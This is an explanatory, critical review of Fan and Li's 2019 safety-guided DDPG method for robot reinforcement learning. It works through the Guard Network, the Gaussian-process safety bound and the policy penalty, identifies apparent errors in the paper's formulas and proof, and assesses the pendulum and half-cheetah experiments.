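# Safety-guided deep reinforcement learning via online Gaussian process estimation (Fan and Li, 2019)

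## What problem were Fan and Li trying to solve?

Fan and Li (2019), in *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation*, proposed a way to reduce the accidents a machine causes while it is learning. Their algorithm estimates how much danger lies ahead after an action, tracks how uncertain that estimate is, and penalises actions that might increase the danger. They tested it on two simulated bodies, a pendulum and a two-legged runner called the half cheetah, and also claimed a statistical guarantee of safety.

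The work comes from Boston University, where Wenchao Li directs the Dependable Computing Laboratory. The laboratory combines machine learning with formal methods, which are techniques for proving that a system meets its specification. Li said in *Wenchao Li*, Boston University's profile of his research, that the trustworthiness of deep learning systems "depends on the ability to assess and demonstrate the safety of such systems". Jiameng Fan, the first author, defended his doctoral thesis in June 2022, as the laboratory announced in Boston University's *Congrats to Jiameng on successfully defending his Ph.D. Thesis!* (2022).

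Fan and Li posted *Safety-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning via Online Gaussian Process Estimation* (2019) on arXiv, a preprint server, on 6 March and revised it on 22 April. In May they presented it in New Orleans at a workshop on safe machine learning, part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, counted 35 accepted papers, of which only 3 dealt with Fan and Li's subject, safe reinforcement learning, and 14 dealt with adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network).

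### Reinforcement learning and its accidents

Suppose a two-legged robot has to learn to walk without falling. At each moment, its state consists of the angles of its joints, their speeds and the tilt of its torso. The robot then takes an action, here a set of torques for its motors. The action leads to a new state and a reward, which is a number computed from a formula the designer chose beforehand. For walking, the formula might be forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. The policy, usually written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to increase the total reward.

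Reward alone is a short-sighted guide. A robot that throws itself forward gains a great deal of speed for half a second and then lies on the floor. Learning algorithms therefore work with a longer view, which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, set out in its standard form. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the average return that follows from taking action a in state s and keeping to the policy afterwards. It obeys a simple recursion, the Bellman equation:

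Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

Here r is the reward for the current step and s′ is the next state. Because of this recursion, a learner can correct its estimate of Q after every step, without waiting for the walk to end.

At the start, though, the robot has no useful estimate of Q. It has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, and most of the early ones are bad. A simulated robot can simply be reset after a fall, but a real one can be wrecked. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Robot Trains Robot* that training on real humanoids remains rare, partly because exploratory actions so easily make them lose their balance. The usual precaution is to hang the robot from a fixed gantry, which limits the movements it can try and tends to drag it about. They instead used a robotic arm to hold up the learner, and even then they worked with a humanoid 56 centimetres tall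 and weighing 3.4 kilograms.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, traced the difficulty to an assumption behind most exploration algorithms. The proofs that these algorithms are efficient assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot take off again by itself after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel argued that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

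Fan and Li note that, in practice, engineers rely on a person or a hard-coded rule to stop the trial. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a typical rule, which ends a training episode once the robot's base is less than 60 centimetres above its lowest point of contact with the floor. This saves time in a simulator, but on a real robot the rule would take effect only when the robot was already falling. A larger reward for good walking doesn't solve the problem either, because a fast policy that falls once in fifty walks may still earn more reward on average than a slow one that never falls.

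### Safety as a property of the whole trajectory

Listing the forbidden states and actions is impractical for a robot with many state variables. Somebody could perhaps draw up such a list for a pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed. But the half cheetah's state has 17 numbers, and dividing each into only ten levels would give 10¹⁷ combinations, before counting actions.

More seriously, the list would often be wrong. A robot leaning well forward may be in the middle of a brisk stride or at the beginning of a fall, depending on what the policy does next. Moldovan and Abbeel constructed a small example in which two policies start in the same state, take the same action and reach the same second state. Under one policy the learner can still get home with probability 0.8, but under the other it is certain to end in a trap. The label "safe" or "unsafe" therefore has to apply to the policy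 rather than to the state and action that both policies share.

Fan and Li therefore score trajectories, meaning whole runs of states and actions. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) had already argued that it is more natural to define safety over a whole trajectory. They used a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost under a fixed limit. Fan and Li drop the limit because the right one may not be known in advance, and instead try to keep the total cost as low as possible. This makes the method easier to apply to an unfamiliar machine, but leaves no agreed threshold at which a policy counts as safe enough.

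Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, point out that a limit on the expected total is weaker than a requirement that holds at every step. The average over many runs can meet the limit even when a few of the runs end badly.

The score is a number c(s, a) for each step. Fan and Li define −c as the "safety cost", which is never negative, so c is never positive. A step with c = 0 is perfectly safe, and the further c is below zero, the more dangerous the step. The paper in places calls c itself the cost function, which makes the sign easy to get backwards, so it is simpler to think of c as a safety signal, where higher is safer.

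For the half cheetah, the signal is c = −‖ω‖², where ω measures the body's rotation. Suppose the walking robot had the same signal in two invented runs of three steps. In one, the robot stumbles and recovers, with rotations of 1, 0.5 and 0, so c is −1, −0.25 and 0. In the other, it begins to topple, with rotations of 0.5, 1 and 2, so c is −0.25, −1 and −4. The toppling run looks safer on the first step alone, but its total is −5.25, compared with −1.25 for the recovery.

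The quantity that the learner needs is the expected total from the present step onward, which is the safety value G. It has the same form as Q, with c in place of the reward and, as Fan and Li write it, no discount:

G(s, a) = average of [ c(s, a) + G(s′, π(s′)) ]

A neural network called the Guard Network learns to estimate G from experience, but a person has to write the formula for c. The network can learn which actions lead to rapid rotation only after someone has decided that rotation is what matters.

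### DDPG

Fan and Li's method builds on Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a learning algorithm that Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2015. Before DDPG, the best-known deep reinforcement learning method chose an action by comparing the values of all available actions. That works for the buttons of a video game but not for motor torques, which vary continuously. Lillicrap and colleagues give the example of an arm with seven joints. Even if each joint has only three settings, the method has to compare 3⁷ = 2,187 actions at every step, and finer control multiplies that number.

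DDPG avoids the comparison by training two networks. The actor serves as the policy, taking in a state and putting out one action. The critic estimates Q for a given state and action. After each step, the algorithm stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, a large store of past experience. It then draws a random batch from the buffer, moves the critic's estimates closer to r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)), and adjusts the actor to choose actions that the critic rates higher. To explore, the algorithm adds random noise to the actor's output. It doesn't adjust this noise for danger, so a robot about to fall gets as much of it as one standing still.

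Fan and Li chose DDPG because it is "off-policy", meaning it can learn about the current policy from steps that an earlier or noisier policy took. Old experience therefore stays useful, and the same stored steps can train both the estimate of future reward and the estimate of future danger.

Neither estimate is guaranteed to be accurate. Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledge that convergence proofs no longer hold once neural networks represent the value function. They also found that the critic's estimates were less accurate on harder tasks, although the policies were often still good. A somewhat inaccurate reward estimate can still rank actions usefully. An error in the safety estimate is more worrying because it may make an action that leads to a fall look safe, and a plain network outputs a single number with no indication of how reliable it is.

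### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) supplies that indication. It is a statistical model that predicts a function's value at a new point and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. *Gaussian Processes for Regression* (Ebden, 2008) gives a one-dimensional example, in which the task is to predict an unknown curve's value at x = 0.2 from six noisy measurements between x = −1.5 and x = 0.

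The model uses a kernel, a formula for how closely the values at two points should resemble each other. In Ebden's example, neighbouring points should have nearly the same value, and the resemblance falls to zero as the distance between points grows. The prediction is a weighted sum of the six measurements, with weights calculated from the kernel. At x = 0.2, just beyond the last measurement, the prediction is 0.95 with a variance of 0.21, or a standard deviation of about 0.46. Far from all six points, the measurements have no influence, so the prediction returns to zero and the variance rises to 1.70, a standard deviation of about 1.3.

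Fan and Li use a pessimistic version of such predictions called the lower confidence bound, which is the prediction minus some multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of 2, the bound in Ebden's example is about 0.03 at x = 0.2 and about −2.6 far from the data. For the walking robot, a "point" is a combination of a state and an action. The bound can stay above zero near combinations the robot has already tried, but it drops for unfamiliar ones, whether or not they are dangerous. The method depends on a suitable kernel. Ebden warns that badly chosen kernel parameters produce nonsense, and this applies to the uncertainty as much as to the prediction.

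### Lyapunov functions

The last idea comes from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines steady. Friction drains energy from a ball rolling in a bowl until the ball rests at the bottom. *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, uses the same reasoning to show that a pendulum with friction must come to rest hanging down, because its energy almost always decreases. This reasoning doesn't require working out the path of the ball or the pendulum.

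A Lyapunov function generalises energy. In the standard definition, which Kushwaha and Biron give, it is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. A ball in a frictionless bowl satisfies the last condition because its energy stays constant, but it rolls back and forth forever. Showing that a system settles therefore requires a strict decrease or a further argument.

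Fan and Li use an upside-down version of the bowl. Their function is zero on a target set, which they describe as the set of terminal states, and negative everywhere else, so its value rises towards zero as the system approaches safety. The inversion follows from the sign of c and makes no substantive difference, since multiplying the function by −1 gives the ordinary bowl.

The right Lyapunov function is known for a ball, but nobody can write one down for a walking robot, and Chow and colleagues complained that earlier uses of these functions in reinforcement learning had depended on hand-crafted ones. Fan and Li propose using the safety value G, which the learner is estimating anyway. In the invented recovery above, G rises at every step, from −1.25 to −0.25 to 0. They treat an action as safe if G at the next step is at least as high as G now, but when they argue that the system settles,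 they describe G as strictly increasing.

### What the paper counts and what it models

Fan and Li count catastrophes rather than unsafe actions. They define a catastrophe as one specific event for each task. In the cheetah task, it is a fall at any point during the run. In the pendulum task, it is a pass through the lowest point, which is harmless but stands in for an accident. A robot could therefore take a hundred risky steps without falling and record no catastrophes.

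The Guard Network estimates the safety value G, and the Gaussian process models the safety change g, the difference between G at the next step and G now. The change alone does not show how safe a situation is. A robot at G = −40 and a robot at G = −1.25 can both have a change of +1, although the first has far more danger ahead of it.

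## How does the method steer an agent away from danger?

Fan and Li call their algorithm Safety-Guided DDPG. It keeps DDPG's actor and critic, adds the Guard Network and the Gaussian process, and repeats this loop:

1. Run the current policy for one episode, recording the next state, the reward and the safety signal c after every action.
2. Calculate the safety change at each step from the Guard Network's estimates, and keep the result only if it passes a plausibility check.
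3. Train the critic and the Guard Network on stored experience.
4. Add the new safety changes to the GP's data and refit the GP.
5. Delete points until the data are back within a fixed size.
6. Update the policy, using the critic and the GP together.

The robot carries out whatever action the actor outputs. The method accounts for safety only in the last step of this loop, when it updates the actor before the next episode. This can make dangerous actions less likely in future, but it cannot stop one that the actor has already chosen.

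### The Guard Network and the safety change

The Guard Network learns in the same way as DDPG's critic. Each stored step supplies a target,

target = c(s, a) + G(s′, π(s′))

and training reduces the squared difference between this target and the network's present estimate of G(s, a). (The printed loss squares only the target. This must be a misprint, since the network could then reduce its loss without limit by lowering its estimate.)

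In the earlier invented example, a robot begins to topple and receives safety signals of −0.25, −1 and −4. Early in training, the network might estimate G at −3 for the first step and −4 for the second. The target for the first step is then −0.25 − 4 = −4.25, so training lowers the estimate from −3 towards −4.25. With repetition, the estimates for earlier steps come to reflect the large negative signal at the end of the run.

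The measured safety change is the difference between two outputs of the network:

ĝ(s, a) = G(s′, π(s′)) − G(s, a)

The measurement for the first step of the toppling run is −4 − (−3) = −1. Fan and Li pass a measurement to the GP only if it lies within σ of c or of −c, where σ is a bound on the measurement noise that the user sets at the start. With σ = 0.1 and c = −0.25 for the first step, the accepted values run from −0.35 to −0.15 and from 0.15 to 0.35, so the algorithm discards the measurement of −1.

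Fan and Li say this filter limits the noise in the GP's data, but they don't explain why a good measurement should lie near c or −c. A later passage seems to add a second filter, which drops changes within σ of zero so that the GP does not overfit near the terminal states. The wording is muddled, and if taken literally, the second filter would also drop everything the first one keeps.

### From measurements to a pessimistic bound

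Let z stand for a pair of a state and an action. The GP holds n such pairs, z₁ to zₙ, together with their measured safety changes, which form the column yₙ. For any new pair z, it predicts a safety change μₙ and an uncertainty σₙ:

μₙ(z) = kₙ(z) (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₙ

σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z) (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(z)ᵀ

Here k is the kernel, kₙ(z) lists its values between z and each stored pair, Kₙ is the matrix of its values among the stored pairs, and I is the identity matrix. σ without a subscript is still the fixed noise bound, while σₙ varies from pair to pair.

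The policy update uses the lower confidence bound,

l(z) = μₙ(z) − β · σₙ(z)

Fan and Li fix β at 2 for the pendulum. For the half cheetah, they calculate β during training with a formula meant to make the bound hold with high probability.

Suppose the GP has stored one pair, with a measured change of 0.5 and a noise bound of 0.1, and the kernel equals 1 for identical pairs. If the robot considers the same pair again, the prediction is about 0.5 and the uncertainty about 0.1, so with β = 2 the bound is about 0.3. For a pair whose kernel value with the stored one is 0.9, the prediction is 0.446, the uncertainty 0.445 and the bound −0.44. For a pair that resembles nothing in the data, the prediction is 0, the uncertainty 1 and the bound −2. Even a fairly similar action can have a negative bound until the GP has more data near it.

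The measured changes appear only in the first formula. Ginsbourger and Schärer (2021) point out in *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances* that a GP's standard deviation depends on where the measurements lie, not on their values. With the kernel settings fixed, σₙ therefore measures only unfamiliarity.

The kernel settings do depend on the measurements. After every iteration, Fan and Li choose the settings that maximise the log marginal likelihood, a score for how probable the model makes the data:

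log p(yₙ) = −½ yₙᵀ(Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹yₙ − ½ log|Kₙ + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is higher when the kernel explains the measured changes well. The second penalises kernels that could fit almost any data, so the fit doesn't simply favour the most flexible one. In the printed algorithm, refitting doesn't update the measurements, which keep the values that earlier versions of the Guard Network produced.

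### The policy update

Fan and Li want the agent to take the action with the highest Q among those whose bound l is at least 0. Even by a pessimistic estimate, such an action does not lower the safety value.

DDPG has no obvious way to enforce a constraint of this kind, because its actor doesn't compare alternatives and training only moves it towards a higher score. There may also be no action that satisfies the constraint. When training starts from scratch, every action fails because an empty GP predicts a change of 0 with high uncertainty everywhere. A penalty avoids both difficulties because the actor can always reduce it, even when it can't reach zero. The paper doesn't give these reasons, but they follow from how DDPG works.

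Its first version of the objective is Q(s, a) + M · l(s, a), where M is a positive number "large enough to force the agent to choose the safe action". This keeps rewarding a higher l even after l has passed zero. Fan and Li then add another aim, which is to improve the GP by trying the action with the largest σₙ among those with l ≥ 0. To combine the two aims they take a weighted sum, and the actor ends up maximising

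Q(s, a) − M · max(0, −l(s, a)) + exp(−l(s, a)²)

The first term is the critic's estimate of future reward. The second is a penalty for failing the test, which is zero when l is zero or more and grows in proportion to how far l falls below zero. With M = 10, an action with l = −2 loses 20 points, but the actor will still learn to take it if the critic's estimate for it is more than about 20 points higher than for the alternatives.

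The third term is never more than 1. It peaks at l = 0 and has almost vanished by l = ±2. Fan and Li include it to encourage informative actions. If two actions have the same predicted change and both pass, the one with l closer to zero is more uncertain, so trying it gives the GP more information. But l is also close to zero when the predicted change and the uncertainty are both small, and then there is little left to learn. In training, the second and third terms both push a negative l upwards. Once l is positive, only the third term acts on it, pushing it gently back down.

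### Starting from a safe trajectory

In a task with many state variables, the early estimates of G are poor, and the GP could converge too early on a wrong estimate of the danger. Fan and Li therefore start such tasks with one recorded run. They remove every step whose safety cost exceeds a threshold, which depends on the system's requirements. They load the remaining steps into the replay buffers for Q and G and also use them as the GP's initial data. For the half cheetah, they use 1,000 such steps, half of the 2,000 points the GP can hold.

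The Guard Network is still untrained, so it cannot supply safety changes for these steps. Fan and Li instead label each step with −c, the negated safety signal. A step with a signal of −0.25 gets a safety change of +0.25, and a perfectly safe step gets 0. Because every starting label is zero or positive, the GP begins with a region of familiar actions that mostly pass the test, surrounded by unfamiliar actions that fail it.

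### What the safety test measures

It may look odd to label a more dangerous step with a larger improvement in safety. Yet −c is exactly the right label. Since G(s, a) is by definition the average of c(s, a) + G(s′, π(s′)), rearranging gives

average of [ G(s′, π(s′)) ] − G(s, a) = −c(s, a)

The left side is the expected change in safety. Since c is never positive, this change is never negative. If the Guard Network were exact, every action would pass the test under every policy, and a more dangerous step would pass by a wider margin. Fan and Li do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their equation.

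The toppling robot shows how this happens. Its true safety values are −5.25, −5 and −4, then 0 once the run has ended. They rise by 0.25, 1 and 4, with the largest rise at the most violent moment. This is because G adds up only the danger still to come, so each step's danger drops out of the sum once the step has passed.

The equation also makes the GP's learning target, −c(s, a), the same for every policy. Only the Guard Network's errors and the range of states that the robot visits can change during training. Fan and Li, however, present the GP as a model of how stability evolves while the policy changes.

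Two familiar actions that lead to the same state, where G is −0.5, illustrate the effect on the policy update. Action A has c = −0.5 and action B has c = −1.5, so their safety values are −1 and −2, and their safety changes are 0.5 and 1.5. The table adds a perfectly safe familiar action and an action the robot has never tried, with β = 2 and M = 10 throughout.

| Action | c | Predicted safety change | Uncertainty | l | Second and third terms together |
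|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.91 |
| B | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.18 |
| Perfectly safe | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.04 |
| Untried | unknown | 0 | 1 | −2 | −19.98 |

The method penalizes the untried action far more than the others, regardless of how dangerous it really is. Because the penalty falls mainly on unfamiliar actions, it tends to keep the robot close to what it has already done. This can prevent accidents if the familiar actions are good ones, as they should be when learning starts from a safe trajectory.

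The objective favours the safer action, A, over B, but only by 0.73 and only because of the small third term. If the critic rated B one point higher, the objective would favour B. The first version, Q + M · l, is worse because it favours B by 10 points. Even in the final version, the perfectly safe action scores below both A and B, because its predicted change is 0 and any uncertainty makes its bound negative.

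The Guard Network correctly ranks A above B, with outputs of −1 and −2. But the policy objective uses only the GP's estimate of the change, not G.

In practice the Guard Network is inexact, particularly early on, and the measured change is then

ĝ(s, a) = −c(s, a) + [ target − G(s, a) ]

where the bracket is the error that training tries to remove. In the toppling example the error was −4.25 + 3 = −1.25, which turned a true change of 0.25 into a measured −1. A negative measurement can therefore carry useful information, because it arises when the next state looks worse than the network had predicted. (If the same action can lead to different next states, some negative measurements will also occur by chance.)

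The filter removes most of this information. Keeping measurements within σ of −c means keeping those with an error of at most σ. The other accepted range, around c, includes some negative values, but these have the wrong sign for a clearly dangerous step. A measurement of −0.25 for the toppling robot's first step passes the filter although it is 0.5 away from the true average.

A discount factor would change the result. Fan and Li print none in the equation for G, but if their program used one, as DDPG does for reward, the expected safety change would be

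|c| − (1 − γ) · |G′|

where G′ is the average safety value at the next step. This can be negative. With γ = 0.99 and G′ = −50, a mild step with c = −0.2 has a change of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and fails. A violent step with c = −2 that leads to the same place has a change of 1.5 and passes, so the discounted test still favours the wrong one of the two.

Comparing the values of states would be a more informative test, because it would detect departures from the policy that lead somewhere worse. The value of a state is the G that results if the robot follows its current policy from there. Suppose the policy would choose A, which makes the present state worth −1. An exploratory action that leads to a state worth −5 changes the value by −4, so it correctly fails the test. However, the test cannot distinguish A from B, because both lead to the same state, and the change for the policy's own action is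 again −c.

### Which data the GP keeps

Because the penalty depends so much on familiarity, it matters which steps remain in the GP's data. The GP cannot keep them all, because the computing time of an ordinary GP grows with the cube of the number of points (Csató and Opper, 2002). *Sparse Online Gaussian Processes*, the paper that makes this point, presents a way to discard the less useful points. On a standard regression problem with 300 training points, the technique could drop almost two thirds of them without a significant loss of accuracy.

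Fan and Li borrow a measure of novelty from this work. A point's novelty is how uncertain a GP would be about it, ignoring noise, given only the other points. Low novelty means that the other points already cover it. Fan and Li sensibly propose deleting the point with the lowest novelty. However, Algorithm 1 deletes the point with the lowest diagonal entry in the inverse of the kernel matrix, which they treat as the novelty. Ginsbourger and Schärer show that this entry is the reciprocal of the novelty, so the printed rule deletes the most novel point.

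Three points are enough to see the difference. Let the first two have a kernel value of 0.9 with each other and 0 with the third, and let each have a value of 1 with itself. Then:

| Point | Novelty | Diagonal entry of the inverse |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.19 | 5.26 |
| Second | 0.19 | 5.26 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |

The rule in the text removes one of the two near-duplicates, while the rule in Algorithm 1 removes the third point, which has no near-duplicate. The GP's uncertainty at that point then returns to its maximum, so the robot gets the same penalty for an action it has already tried safely as for one it has never tried. Fan and Li also check for highly correlated data after each episode, which might remove some of the duplicates but would not restore the third point.

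Csató and Opper avoid the problem by scoring each point as the size of its weight in the GP's prediction divided by the diagonal entry, and they delete the point with the lowest score. The slip in Algorithm 1 may be only a printing error. The code used for the experiments would settle both this and the question of a discount factor, but Fan and Li link to two videos and no code. Their deposit in Boston University's repository holds only the manuscript, and the Dependable Computing Laboratory's *Software* page links only to the laboratory's GitHub account, without naming a program for this paper.

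## Do the proof and the experiments support the claim of safer training?

In their abstract, Fan and Li promise policies with "provable stability certificates", but the proof gives little support for this. The experiments are more encouraging, though they don't show which part of the method produced the results.

### The guarantee

The only formal result is Lemma 1, which Fan and Li adapt from *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* by Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017). It limits the gap between the GP's prediction and the true safety change g:

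|g(z) − μₙ₋₁(z)| ≤ βₙ · σₙ(z)

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds after any number of measurements n. The user chooses δ, say 0.01. The multiplier is

βₙ = √B + 4σ · √(γₙ₋₁ + 1 + ln(2/δ))

Here B is an upper limit on the squared norm of g, and the norm measures how sharply g varies. γ is the most information that the measurements so far could carry about g. With σ = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, β is about 2.6 if the norm is at most 1, and about 6.6 if it is at most 5. When β is large enough, the lower confidence bound l is a true lower bound on the safety change.

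Chowdhury and Gopalan proved their version for algorithms that use noisy trials to find the best option, such as the best price for a product. Their proof assumes a fixed function, measurement errors that average zero regardless of earlier results, a known kernel, and a known limit on the function's norm. None of these assumptions clearly holds for a robot that learns by Fan and Li's method.

### A moving function and biased errors

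The safety change depends on the policy, and the algorithm changes the policy after every episode. Fan and Li argue that the guarantee still holds because the bound depends only on the data currently in the GP. But those data come from many different policies and many versions of the Guard Network, so they may not all describe the same function.

An exact Guard Network would remove this difficulty, since the expected safety change would then equal −c under every policy. But the lemma would still be of little use, because it would only bound a quantity whose formula the designer had already written down.

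A guarantee for a function that actually changes needs a further assumption. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, extended SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying only settings that a GP marks as safe. Their guarantee requires a known limit on how much the function can change from one moment to the next, which they subtract as a safety margin. In a simulated gas-compressor station, allowing for change over time led to 73.9% fewer violations than SafeOpt among the settings marked safe, but the algorithm recognised 40.0% less of the truly safe region. Fan and Li set no limit on how far one policy update can move g and subtract no margin for it.

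Fan and Li assume that the measurement errors lie between −σ and σ, but Chowdhury and Gopalan's condition also requires them to average zero. A network that learns from its own estimates can easily overestimate the value of the same situation many times in a row. Suppose the GP holds 100 measurements for almost the same state and action, each 0.05 too high. With σ = 0.1, every error is within the limit, and the GP's uncertainty has fallen to about 0.01. With β = 2, the interval extends only 0.02 to either side of a prediction that is about 0.05 too high, so it misses the true value.

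The filter doesn't keep the errors within σ, because it also accepts measurements near c, which have the wrong sign. With c = −1 and σ = 0.1, such an error can be twenty times the assumed limit.

### The unknown norm

The norm depends on the kernel, and is higher for a function that changes sharply between points that are similar under the kernel. Since Fan and Li refit the kernel after every iteration, the norm of g can change even when g does not.

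For the pendulum, Fan and Li fix β at 2 instead of calculating it, to save computing time. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues made the same choice for a pendulum experiment in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), and acknowledged that it gives high confidence for each state separately but not for all states together. A normally distributed quantity falls more than two standard deviations below its mean about 2.3% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated GP would give a lower bound that is too high at, on average, four or five of the 200 steps in a pendulum episode.

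In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such shortcuts on safety. They ran SafeOpt on an artificial function 10,000 times for each of three choices of β and counted the runs that tried at least one unsafe setting.

| Choice of β | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated, with the norm set too low | 1,338 |
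| Calculated, with the true norm | 0 |

The calculated versions used δ = 0.01, which would allow about 100 unsafe runs. These numbers do not carry over directly to Fan and Li's agent, which uses the bound differently, but they show that β = 2 is not a safe default, even for a smooth function of one variable.

For the half cheetah, Fan and Li estimate the norm from the GP's data. Their formula is

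B² = yᵀ K y

where y holds the safety changes at the stored points and K is the kernel matrix. The standard formula for the smoothest function through those points has the inverse of K instead. To see why, write the function as a weighted sum of kernels centred on the points, with weights α. Its squared norm is αᵀKα. Its values at the points are y = Kα, so α = K⁻¹y, and substituting this gives yᵀK⁻¹y.

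Suppose two points have a kernel value of 0.9 with each other and 1 with themselves. If the safety changes there are 1 and −1, the function jumps between two similar points, and the correct squared norm is 20. The printed formula gives 0.2. If the changes are 1 and 1, the correct value is 1.05 and the printed formula gives 3.8. The printed formula therefore produces a narrow interval where a wide one is needed. It would be correct if y stood for the weights, so this may be another misprint. Fan and Li also use B inconsistently, as a limit on the norm in one assumption and on the squared norm in Lemma 1.

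Restoring the inverse would not be enough, because a finite set of measurements generally yields only an underestimate of the norm (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026, *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*). The formula gives the norm of the smoothest function that fits the data, and the real function may be much rougher between the points. An underestimate makes β too small, which is more dangerous than making it too large. The same paper offers a better estimate, based on how the norm grows as the points become denser, but it requires noise-free measurements and a way to collect them safely, and a robot in training has neither.

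In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues compared guessed norms with estimated ones on simulated machines. They first trained a policy for each machine, then altered the simulator and let SafeOpt tune a small correction to the policy. When the guess was low, SafeOpt frequently broke the safety threshold, for example by crashing a lunar lander. When the guess was high, it mostly explored very little or stopped early. On the half cheetah, it hardly explored even with the low guess, because its grid of possible corrections was too coarse for six dimensions. Fan and Li's GP has to cover 23 dimensions, 17 for the state and 6 for the action.

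Tokmak and colleagues' own algorithm stayed safe on all the machines and improved the reward on each. To estimate the real function's norm, it generates many random functions that fit the measurements and takes a high value from among their norms. In a test on 200 artificial functions, this estimate was too low only twice. The guarantee assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, which Tokmak and colleagues concede amounts to a prior belief about the real function.

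No general solution has appeared since. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers cannot currently derive a limit on the norm from what they typically know about a machine. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes the limit is known. Fan and Li's difficulty is therefore common, but their claim of a guarantee still depends on knowing this limit.

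### From the lemma to the robot

Even a correct interval would not make the robot safe, because a high enough expected reward can outweigh the penalty on a negative l. Fan and Li don't report the penalty weight M they used or show that any value of M would prevent this.

Fan and Li also give no argument that l ≥ 0 prevents falls. Berkenkamp and colleagues, who do give an argument of this kind, use almost the same formula for β but apply it to the machine's physics, which stays the same when the policy changes. They then divide the state space into small cells and check that a Lyapunov function decreases in every cell of a region, with a margin for the gaps between the checked points. If the check succeeds, the machine stays in that region with high probability, and they collect data only there. The number of cells grows so quickly with the number of state variables that they demonstrated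 the method only on a pendulum. Fan and Li can handle a half cheetah because they leave out this check, but without it they have no certificate of safety.

### The pendulum

The task is to swing a pendulum up and balance it upright. The reward is negative and decreases as the angle from upright, the speed and the torque increase. Fan and Li use the same formula for the safety signal.

Ordinary DDPG reached an average return of −244.9 after 500,000 steps. Fan and Li's agent matched that performance after about 40,000 steps, or 200 episodes. They also report that their agent had no catastrophes during training, meaning the pendulum never passed through the bottom.

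That last result is hard to explain. Fan and Li limit the torque so that the motor cannot lift the pendulum directly. From a low starting position, the pendulum has to swing back and forth through the bottom to gain height, and every pass should count as a catastrophe. Either all the random starting positions were high or the count left out some passes, and Fan and Li do not say which. The method also cannot have prevented any catastrophe in the first episode, because the agent completes that episode before the first policy update.

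Because the reward and the safety signal are identical, the experiment cannot show how the agent behaves when speed and safety conflict. The Guard Network also receives no information that the critic lacks, so the faster learning must come from the GP terms in the policy update or from some difference in the training set-up.

### The half cheetah

In the half cheetah task, reward and safety do differ. The reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, while the safety signal penalises rotation of the body. Fan and Li gave both agents the same initial trajectory, which is fair, since the extra data alone might otherwise have explained any advantage.

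Fan and Li's agent reached the baseline after about 50,000 steps, while DDPG took 700,000 steps to reach an average return of 4,976.8. They report that their agent also fell less often, but they plot the falls without giving a number in the text for either agent. The GP adds computing time to every update, so they also compared the agents after equal wall-clock training time. Their agent still earned more reward and fell less.

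Fan and Li also tested a frozen GP, which kept its initial data throughout training. The two versions performed about equally at first, but later the agent with the frozen GP earned less reward and fell more often, which they attribute to the GP's growing inaccuracy. This is good evidence that updating the GP helps, but it doesn't show that the GP has learned to recognise danger. With most common kernels, a GP's bound is nearly constant far from its data. Once the policy has moved away from the initial trajectory, a frozen GP therefore penalises every action by about the same amount and no longer guides the actor's choices. An updated GP would still guide them even if it measured only familiarity.

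### What the initial trajectory supplies

In an appendix, Fan and Li compare two initial trajectories over seven training runs:

| Initial trajectory | Return | Total safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| High performance | 4,985.20 | 141.30 |
| Low performance | 2,438.00 | 64.95 |

The better trajectory scored slightly more than DDPG's average after 700,000 steps. An agent that starts from it has already seen an example of nearly final behaviour, and somebody must already have a controller that can produce it. Fan and Li do not say which trajectory they used in the main comparison. If it was the better one, the agent reached the baseline in 50,000 steps partly by staying close to a good example.

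DDPG had the same 1,000-step example and still needed 700,000 steps, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. But DDPG mixes the example with everything else in its buffer and has no equivalent of the GP penalty to keep it close to the example. Fan and Li note that their result agrees with earlier work in which a few demonstrations sped up learning.

The results with the weaker trajectory are better evidence for the method. Fan and Li report that training was safe with either trajectory, so the agent does not seem to need a near-perfect example to avoid falls. The better trajectory brought the policy closer to the optimum and made the results less variable. Fan and Li give no final returns for this comparison, so it is hard to judge how much the agent improved on the weaker example.

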